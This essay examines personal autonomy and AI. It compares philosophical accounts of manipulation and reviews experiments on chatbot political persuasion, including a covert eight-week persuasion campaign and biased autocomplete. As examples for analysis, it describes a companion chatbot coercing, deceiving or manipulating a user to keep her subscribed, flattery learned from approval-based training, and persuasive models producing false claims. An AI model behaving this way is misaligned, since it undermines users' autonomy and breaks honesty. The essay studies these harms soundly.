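A man of thirty thinks for a year and then resolves to follow one wise adviser about work, marriage and friendship for the rest of his life. He endorses the arrangement wholeheartedly and would not be alienated by its history, so Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts do little to explain why it seems troubling. An account based on reasons does better, because it makes his autonomy depend on what he would do if the adviser became foolish or cruel. If he would leave, he still supervises his own life, though only loosely. If he has resolved never to reconsider, he stopped responding to reasons when he made that resolution. In Pettit's view, his agreement doesn't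 help unless he can also leave.

Still, many people would hesitate to say that a nun who has taken a vow of obedience lacks autonomy. Her obedience expresses commitments that run through the rest of her life, as Graff's condition of coherence requires. The man's case is closer to hers if he follows the adviser for the sake of something he believes in than if he does so because he finds decisions tiring.

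Finally, an algorithm can give someone a new taste. A music app, tuned to keep its users listening, steers a man towards fado, a style of Portuguese song, and after a year he loves it. Suppose he would have closed the app if he had noticed what it was doing. His love of fado then fails Christman's 1991 conditions, because he would have resisted its development. It passes Christman's later test, because when he learns what the app did, he is annoyed with the company but keeps listening to fado. The later test seems to give the better answer, because if a friend had secretly set out to make him love fado, he could resent that and still consider the taste his own.

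The verdict changes if the app gives him a love of slot-machine videos, and he watches them for hours and despises himself for it. The verdict is less clear if the app has changed the standards by which he judges his tastes, because his approval would then be weak evidence. Christman does not count reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, but a feed that only makes one result more likely is a borderline case.

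### A working definition for AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines autonomy for research on AI systems as a capacity for self-rule with two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation.

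Dworkin also uses the term "authenticity", but this definition includes a condition about origins that he kept separate. Read strictly, it makes the man's love of fado inauthentic if the app's steering was manipulation, even though he would never disown that love. Agency includes Raz's range of options and much of what philosophers usually call freedom. Competence is close to Christman's condition of the same name. Because competence supports both authenticity and agency, losing a skill can count as damage to autonomy even when a person's values don't change. Case D mainly involves this kind of damage, while case C threatens authenticity.

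The definition does not explicitly include non-domination or the self-trust that relational accounts emphasise. Bengio and colleagues mention psychological research on people's sense of owning their actions, but that sense can be mistaken. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can still feel in control after an AI system has become the real cause of their actions. They ran simulations in which AI systems gave truthful, non-coercive recommendations to simple artificial agents. Small random biases could grow through repetition, and systems that could affect the agents' values drastically changed the agents' goals, even when the systems had only a tenth or a hundredth of the influence of other factors. These agents were far simpler than people, so the simulations show only how agency could shrink without lies or pressure.

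The definition also leaves open how much competence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which people have if they are independent, answer for what they do and can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which means being as authentic as possible, free of influences that manipulate or distort the self. The woman in case D can probably still speak for herself. She falls short of the ideal, but so does everybody else. Using the ideal to classify people is also dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others have deemed children, people with certain cognitive disabilities and members of oppressed groups non-autonomous in this way. It is more accurate, and kinder, to name the particular decisions the woman can no longer make alone.

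### Is losing autonomy a harm in itself?

Imagine the woman in case D ten years later. The advice has been excellent throughout. Her marriage is happier, she sees her sister often, and she is content. She also no longer decides anything important without the chatbot. One argument that it has done her no harm goes like this:

1. Deciding for oneself is valuable only for what it brings, such as choices that suit one's life and protection against bad advice.
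2. She has at least as much of these benefits as she would have had by deciding for herself.
3. Therefore, she has lost nothing that matters.

Someone who accepts this can still worry that if the company shut down or changed the chatbot, she would face decisions she could no longer make. But this is a worry about risk, like the worry about a house without fire insurance. It shrinks as the chatbot becomes more reliable, and a good substitute would remove most of it.

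Orthonomy, or being rightly governed, offers some support for this argument. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* describes one version, in which a person should be moved by what she values, as strongly as she values it, but need not endorse every desire. Good advice might bring the woman closer to this than her own decisions did when she was tired or angry. However, the standard depends on how much weight she gives things in her own deliberation, so if she stops deliberating, there is less and less for the advice to match.

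The opposing argument compares two lives:

1. In one life the woman makes her own decisions, and in the other she follows advice, but the events and her feelings are otherwise the same.
2. The life in which she decides is better for her.
3. The only relevant difference is that she decides.
4. Therefore, deciding has value for her apart from its results.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the first life is better. A critic can say that people believe this only because those who let others decide for them often get exploited in ordinary life, and that people remain suspicious even when told to ignore that risk. This is a fair point, but it may not explain the whole reaction. Few parents would want to plan every hour of a grown daughter's life, even if they were certain that they would plan it well and that she would enjoy it.

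An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* gives two reasons why people want to be autonomous. They want to be accountable for what they do, and they don't want to be at war with themselves. The contented woman is not at war with herself, so only accountability can matter much in her case. She is still responsible for the messages she sends, but if her sister asked why she had sent one, she might only be able to say that the chatbot had suggested it.

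Mitelut and colleagues go further and treat agency as necessary for well-being. If they are right, the woman can't be doing as well as she seems to be. Someone who thinks she is doing well will want an argument for their view.

The answer also depends on which account of autonomy is correct. Baumann (2008) holds that any theory of autonomy should describe a valuable condition of persons. The woman is still autonomous if autonomy only requires endorsing one's motives, but she may have lost much of her autonomy if it requires competence or responsiveness to one's own reasons. Anyone who calls her loss a harm in itself therefore has to defend both a demanding account of autonomy and the claim that autonomy of that kind is worth having for its own sake.

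Even then, the harm might be smaller than the benefit. If her own decisions had kept leading her back to violent partners, she could be better off overall with the chatbot. And even if she was harmed, she was not necessarily wronged. The man who chose an adviser for life may have damaged his own autonomy, but if he understood what he was doing, it is hard to say that anybody wronged him. The woman, however, asked for help with one evening's decision at a time and never chose to stop making her own decisions.

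## Persuasion, manipulation and wrongful influence

Whether an AI system wrongs the people it influences depends partly on how it influences them. A friend who talks someone out of a bad marriage changes her life far more than an advertiser who sells her the wrong shampoo, but most people would object more to the advertiser. The usual explanation is that the friend gave her reasons and the advertiser manipulated her. That explanation needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers wrote most definitions with human manipulators in mind.

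### Five ways to keep a subscriber

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start from a standard division of influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Suppose that a woman wants to cancel her subscription to a companion chatbot. The chatbot could try to keep her in any of these ways:

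- Coercion: it threatens to send her private conversations to her partner unless she renews.
- Exploitation: it triples the price on the night she leaves home, when she has nobody else to talk to. She may still be better off paying, since exploiting people doesn't have to leave them worse off.
- Deception: it tells her, falsely, that she will need an active account to use her chat history in court.
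- Rational persuasion: it shows her how often she used it last month, what that cost, and what the free version lacks.
- Manipulation without deception: it waits until she is upset, then reminds her of the worst night it helped her through.

El-Sayed and colleagues set coercion and exploitation aside because in 2024 they considered these capabilities largely hypothetical. A chatbot that can send email could carry out the threat in the first example, so coercion belongs on the list.

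They quote a definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. By that definition, the invented custody rule in case B is not deception if the chatbot simply got the law wrong.

El-Sayed and colleagues call an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, and works by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The reasons can involve emotions, but the audience must be able to follow them, so overwhelming someone with legal jargon doesn't qualify. Conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame the client about her body.

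### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. According to the short definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in the way people make decisions. The hiddenness explains why manipulation feels different from a threat. Someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint knows why she is doing it, whereas someone who was manipulated may find out much later that another person's plan had guided a decision she thought was her own.

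However, some manipulation seems to happen in the open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he repeats that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an online marketing specialist who is about to turn thirty and keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

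A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that open pressure isn't manipulation. On this view, Janice's father coerced her if she couldn't resist, and she gave in for a bad reason if she could. Neither description quite fits, because Janice could have gone to New York, but her father made it much harder than it should have been.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, then whether a car salesman manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. The easiest remedy would then be to teach customers to be more alert, without requiring the salesman to change. Extending the definition to attempts at hidden influence would answer this objection but would not resolve the Janice case.

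### False beliefs, excessive steering and carelessness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also go wrong, by dwelling on something that matters less to the choice. For example, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

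Noggle judges manipulation by the norms the manipulator accepts, so in his view a preacher who sincerely believes in hell doesn't manipulate people by frightening them with it. Other philosophers, including Barnhill, judge it by whether the resulting belief or emotion is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential one, but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that pressure can manipulate people who have no false belief or unsuitable emotion. A parent may buy a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, and a user may stay online because her companion chatbot pleads with her whenever she says goodnight, even though she knows it is a program. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the examples, but does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

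Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. According to Graff, Baron thinks manipulative people get wrong how much to steer others, when, and towards what ends, because they don't see others as capable of making their own decisions. The opposite vice, which Baron calls isolationism, is to influence others too little. The chatbot in case D would fit the first vice if it always told the woman what to do and never asked what she thought, and the second if it had no comment when she described being hit. Baron's account suits months of conversation better than a single reply, since one act isn't enough to show a vice.

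Klenk thinks the manipulator's fault is carelessness. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. On this view, a salesman who knows that a car would suit his customer is still manipulative if he talks about how envious the customer's colleagues will be, and would have done so whether or not it showed the customer a reason to buy.

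This definition covers both hidden and open manipulation. It also covers parents who trick small children into wearing coats. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so in Klenk's usage, calling something manipulative is not in itself a criticism.

### Influence that nobody intended

All these definitions attribute a state of mind to the manipulator. A fraudster writing a scam message has that state of mind, but it is much less clear who has it when a ranking algorithm selects an advertisement or a chatbot selects a comforting fact.

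Graff considers whether the company, individual employees or the algorithm itself might have the intention. Most philosophers who analyse group intentions trace them back to individuals, and companies manage their public statements too carefully for those to be good evidence of what they intend. Each employee may work on a small part of the system without foreseeing what the whole will do. The idea that an algorithm can have intentions is so controversial that Graff thinks critics of online influence should not rely on it.

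A company's intentions are hard to establish, partly for lack of evidence, though internal documents sometimes leak. In 2017 a newspaper obtained an internal Facebook document about detecting when teenagers, some as young as 14, felt "stressed", "useless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements, so the document is clearer evidence of what the company could do than of what it intended.

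If we simply drop the requirement of intention, too many things count as manipulation. Graff shows this by replacing the advertisement in the example of Alice and the concert tickets with a message from her friend Brandon. Just after the party photographs have made her insecure, Brandon happens to ask if she would like to go to the concert. Alice agrees in the same anxious state, so her decision is no more rational than before. But Brandon had no idea how she felt, so it would be odd to say he manipulated her.

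Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson propose a condition that distinguishes the two situations without referring to anyone's mental states. Behaviour that influences people is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. Brandon would have sent the same message if Alice had been in an excellent mood, whereas the website showed her the advertisement after the photographs because similar users tend to click on it then. Their *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University) applies the condition to Instagram's recommendations and also requires that the influence tend to bypass rational decision-making. *Rethinking Manipulation*, also from Cardiff University, similarly holds that influence such as microtargeted advertising can be non-accidental because it has a function, even if nobody intends it.

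Graff thinks this is a good start but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular output. The objection is weaker for general tendencies. Engineers can train two versions of a model, one with users' thumbs-up votes included in the training score and one without, and compare how much each flatters people. If the version trained with the votes flatters more, users' liking for flattery partly explains the flattery. The comparison would not show whether flattery bypasses anyone's reasoning.

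Klenk's idea of carelessness also fits some training methods. When developers score replies by approval, a reply that merely pleases earns as much credit as one that reveals a good reason. But developers such as OpenAI also score replies for correctness, so the carelessness is only partial.

In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) defines manipulation as any subtle and covert influence that AI systems have on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The influence must be hidden, but it need not be intended. Hardly anyone is fully aware of what influences them, so the definition risks covering almost every long conversation. For example, a user might harmlessly pick up a chatbot's frequent use of semicolons without noticing.

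### Risking someone's autonomy

Graff leaves open whether the website manipulated Alice, and looks instead at the risk it took with her autonomy. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a preventable risk of significant harm, whatever one's intentions.
2. Undermining people's autonomy harms them.
3. Some online influence predictably risks undermining users' autonomy, and companies could refrain from it.
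4. Therefore, such influence is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts morally against what the companies do but that other considerations can outweigh it.

The argument is based on an analogy with negligence. A housing company is at fault if its badly maintained building collapses on tenants, even though it wished them no harm. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can show which of them will get cancer. The critics of online influence whom Graff discusses therefore don't have to prove that any particular purchase was not Alice's own.

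A single evening at a concert matters little to Alice's autonomy. Her autonomy suffers more if she has decided to spend her free evenings learning French and the website targets her when she feels insecure so reliably that she never does. Graff gives two reasons to expect this kind of effect. Algorithms can track moods through clicks, scrolling and cursor movements that a friend would never see. They also exploit any mood that improves the metrics they are trained to increase, while a decent friend would play on Alice's feelings only for something important.

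One objection is that people often decide badly even without algorithms. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so the argument only requires that algorithms leave users less autonomous than they would otherwise have been.

Taken literally, the view is too broad. A charismatic philosophy teacher predictably turns a few students into disciples who repeat her opinions, and she could avoid this by teaching less engagingly. Close friends risk relying too much on each other's judgement, a risk they wouldn't run if they weren't friends. Even a pro tanto wrong needs a justification, but good teachers and friends don't seem to be doing anything that needs one.

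Graff writes only about online influence, and elsewhere sets a higher bar, requiring a high probability that the influence will leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. The influence of most friends falls below this bar, as does the teacher's if most of her students leave her class better at weighing reasons than when they arrived.

Advertising is harder to judge. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising. If Phillips is right, most billboards fall well below Graff's bar, and online advertisements meet it only if targeting makes them much more powerful. Graff illustrates how this could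 happen but leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work, which makes the third step the least secure.

The higher bar also excludes too much. Exposing someone to asbestos can be wrong even if the chance of cancer is small. Similarly, if a chatbot with a hundred million users leaves one in a thousand unable to make ordinary decisions alone, no user faces a high probability of this harm, but it happens to 100,000 people.

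A better test would take more from negligence law. Graff says the company in the example knew or should have known of the risk and took no steps to prevent it. Under this test, the teacher does nothing wrong if she encourages her students to argue with her, even though a few become disciples anyway. A chatbot company does wrong if it can see from its own data that some users are losing the ability to decide and it changes nothing. The test would need a standard of reasonable care for chatbots, similar to the building codes that builders have.

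### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose a chatbot frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics. His health improves, but many people would still say the chatbot treated him badly. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person then believes, does or suffers. The smoker suffers only process harm. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that systems meant to improve people's health or learning may use manipulative means.

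According to El-Sayed and colleagues, rational persuasion does no process harm but can have harmful outcomes. Good arguments for a healthier diet can lead someone into an eating disorder. Sound advice can persuade a person to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

Graff would dispute the claim about process, since giving Alice a good reason to go out can still pull her away from her French. Graff also cites Mitchell and Douglas's argument that even persuading people online with reasons can wrong them by harming their autonomy.

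El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think process harms are less open to dispute, since people widely agree that manipulation is harmful. But people agree less about what counts as manipulation. Manipulation as Klenk defines it is so common that much of it may be harmless.

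An output can also be manipulative without causing process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs as ones that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. The invented statistics can meet this definition even if the smoker dismisses them and his decision-making is undamaged.

Process harm is not the same as influence harm, and outcome harm is not the same as content harm. A manipulative technique often consists of particular words. If a chatbot tells the woman in our cases that everyone who loves her will be ashamed if she leaves her partner, a reviewer can mark the sentence in a transcript without knowing anything else about her. El-Sayed and colleagues' list of techniques includes fearmongering, gaslighting, flattery and false claims of expertise, all of which can appear in one reply. Outcome harm, however, can follow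 from a reply that looks faultless.

| | A reviewer can see the problem in one output | A reviewer needs to know the user or the history |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | The chatbot says that everyone who loves her will be ashamed of her | The chatbot raises the subject only late at night, when she tends to give in |
| Outcome harm | A reply encourages a user to hurt himself, and he does | Ordinary advice on counting calories makes an underweight user ill |

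The forged nude in case A has no place in the table, because El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction concerns only persuasion.

Checks on single outputs can therefore catch some process harm. They are less useful for detecting cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues also list, because a reviewer has to know what the reply left out.

### A warranted appeal to fear

Suppose the woman tells the chatbot that her partner has begun threatening her with a knife. The chatbot vividly describes what he could do to her and the children, and she leaves that night, terrified. Her fear suits the situation, so Noggle's definition doesn't count this as manipulation. Neither does the hidden-influence view, because she can see that the chatbot is warning her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that graphic warnings against smoking or against texting while driving are not obviously manipulative,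 even if they tell people nothing new.

On Klenk's definition, whether the warning was manipulative depends on why the chatbot used fear. If the chatbot's designers wanted users to understand the dangers they face, the vivid detail revealed a reason to leave and was not manipulative. If they tuned it to say whatever made users comply, the same warning was manipulative, even though the woman was just as fortunate to receive it.

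This case is difficult for anyone who identifies manipulation by technique. El-Sayed and colleagues list stimulating negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, so a reviewer who flagged every frightening reply would flag this one. Their full definition works better because it excludes the reply, which neither exploits a bias nor misrepresents anything. But to apply that definition, the reviewer has to know whether there really is a knife.

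### A one-sided set of true facts

Every fact the chatbot gives in case C is relevant and true, so its answer counts as rational persuasion if El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is read literally. But the answer is also a clear example of cherry-picking, because it omits the reasons to leave. The definition would work better if it required the facts to be fairly selected.

Every adviser has to select what to say and what to say first, but this doesn't justify leaving things out in order to steer someone. A surgeon describing an operation, for example, must begin with either the 90% who survive or the 10% who die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a man on a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

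It therefore matters how the chatbot came to select these facts. If a charity runs it and has secretly instructed it to keep couples together by omitting reasons to separate, that is manipulation under most of the definitions, though it may not be under Noggle's if the charity sincerely thinks those reasons are irrelevant.

Suppose instead that nobody gave such an instruction, but that during training users preferred answers that dwelt on happy memories. Noggle's definition no longer applies, because nobody was trying to mislead her. Neither does Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, which requires that someone intended to hide the influence. Pepp and co-authors can still call it manipulation if this kind of answer tends to bypass people's reasoning. But if the omission was a fluke, and the chatbot would have given a balanced answer if she had asked again, they would not call it manipulation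 either.

The woman reads the same words in each case and understands her situation equally badly. The cases differ in whom she can blame and how many other people are likely to get the same slanted answer. Graff's view accounts for these differences better than the definitions of manipulation do. The charity's instruction and the skewed training both create a risk that someone could have predicted, but an isolated fluke may not.

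### Flattery on request

A woman asks a chatbot to tell her how brilliant she is the night before a job interview, and it does. Nothing about this is hidden, and she can feel better without believing the praise. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly submit to persuasion for constructive purposes, as in coaching or weight management. The chatbot isn't being sycophantic, since nothing in her request calls for correction. The pep talk may still be manipulative under Klenk's definition if the chatbot would have praised her whether or not the praise pointed to any real strengths, but that would not make it wrong.

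But she asked only for enough confidence to get through an interview. If she makes the same request every night for a year and comes to believe that only a fool would not promote her, the chatbot has changed how she sees herself in a way she didn't ask for.

The case is also different if she asks the chatbot to tell her she is right to stay with her partner. She may then treat its agreement as evidence, even though she had asked it to agree. A good friend might say something kind and then ask what had happened that day.

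## Effects on what people believe

Talking to an AI system can change people's opinions, and experimenters have measured this effect in tens of thousands of people. It is harder to measure whether the change damages their autonomy. If a man supports a policy more after a chat than before it, the chatbot may have given him a good reason or just worn him down, and his ratings of the policy would look the same either way. Experiments therefore need to show how the persuasion works as well as how strong it is.

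### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular stance on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's stance, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

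Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and co-authors randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). Roughly a third of the effect remained a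 month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

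When the researchers contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. One conversation can therefore still affect beliefs months later, but only slightly. It would be odd to call that a serious loss of self-government, so concerns about autonomy have to be mainly about repeated persuasion or how the persuasion works.

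### More claims, more persuasion

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but tuned differently by OpenAI, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. Many people had expected the danger to come from larger models or from messages that exploit personal data.

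The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could use the same method.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. That basic instruction worked better than two techniques from the study of political persuasion: recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences.

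The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and density explained 44% of the variation between the experiments' conditions. Waldron reports that the chatbot in Lin and co-authors' study was far less persuasive when it could not use facts.

In a more direct test, part of the 2026 contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limits changed several things at once, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

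Information density may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations were less effective at changing behaviour than at changing opinions.

Persuasive models also made more false claims. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (roughly six or seven) were inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

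Lin and co-authors told their chatbots to stick to facts, yet in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others did. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to make more claims runs out of true ones and starts producing false ones.

Made-up claims don't seem to make models more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its output contained more falsehoods but persuaded people no better. Models seem to produce falsehoods as a by-product of being pushed to make more claims.

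### Does this count as rational persuasion?

When a polite chatbot cites evidence to someone who knows its purpose, this seems close to rational persuasion. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the political scientist Ethan Porter says the results show that facts can be "the bedrock of successful persuasion". The philosopher Adina Roskies also finds the results encouraging, but warns that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate.

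People who focus mainly on the content of outputs can argue that false claims are the whole problem. Fact-checkers can find these claims, and the results of Hackenburg and colleagues' automated checker closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. On this view, once a developer has removed the false claims, only ordinary advocacy remains, which nobody calls a harm when a debater does it.

The other side can use the same evidence. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, removing them makes people better informed but leaves the chatbot about as influential as before. There is also evidence that participants in the 2026 experiments weren't examining what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as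 accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands a person's scrutiny, but these participants rejected very little. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, argues that participants were persuaded by the quantity of arguments, not their quality.

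That conclusion goes further than the data. Nobody can check 37 claims during a 15-minute chat, and a reasonable person often accepts a plausible statement from a source that is usually right, as a patient does with her doctor. If the statement is false, the person has reasoned properly from bad information. This is a content harm like the one in case B, where a chatbot invents a custody rule.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people respond to the reasons themselves. In the third, they respond to length, which is usually a fair clue among humans because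 it is hard to find twenty arguments for a bad idea. But a chatbot can produce twenty arguments for whichever side it is given, so the length of its list doesn't indicate a strong case. An experiment that padded conversations with true but irrelevant claims would help show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

Rand points out that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". In case C, for example, a chatbot tells a woman only the true things that favour staying with her partner. She thinks she is getting advice, whereas the participants in Lin and co-authors' study knew they were talking to an advocate and could allow for that.

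It is uncertain whether people do allow for this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists, it persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection. Both results suggest that people can be more cautious when they know they should be, which is a reason to warn them.

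*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to judge a model's influence without analysing each argument. It compares how people's views change after talking to the model with how they changed in deliberative polls, where citizens receive balanced material and discuss it with one another. A model that moves people in the same direction may be helping them think, but it might also be flattering them, so the comparison is more useful as a warning sign than as proof that their autonomy is intact.

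### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all the political experiments above, researchers directed participants to the topic and kept them on it. Quattrociocchi expected larger effects in daily life, where people use AI continuously and may forget to be wary of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this prediction in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

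Researchers built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for a month. They then changed its instructions for some users so that, for eight weeks, it argued against those users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

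The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

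The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to argue for basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

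Users exposed to the hidden campaign were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably change more minds but also lose more customers.

This should reassure anyone who fears that a company could quietly change its users' politics with one instruction, because the kind of influence that most people would call manipulation was about a tenth as strong as open argument. It is less reassuring about a company that trained a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try, or that slanted answers across many subjects at once. They think outside auditors could detect such slanting more easily. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more careful than usual.

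The small average effect doesn't rule out process harm either, because the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view while helping with something else.

### Writing assistants with opinions

Hidden influence seems to work much better when people are already writing about the subject. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant offered sentence completions that the researchers had biased towards one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

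Afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the position in the assistant's suggestions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. This is close in size to the effect of the open conversation about basic income, although the issues differ and the comparison is rough. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

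The method comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that argued for or against it. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent raters, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

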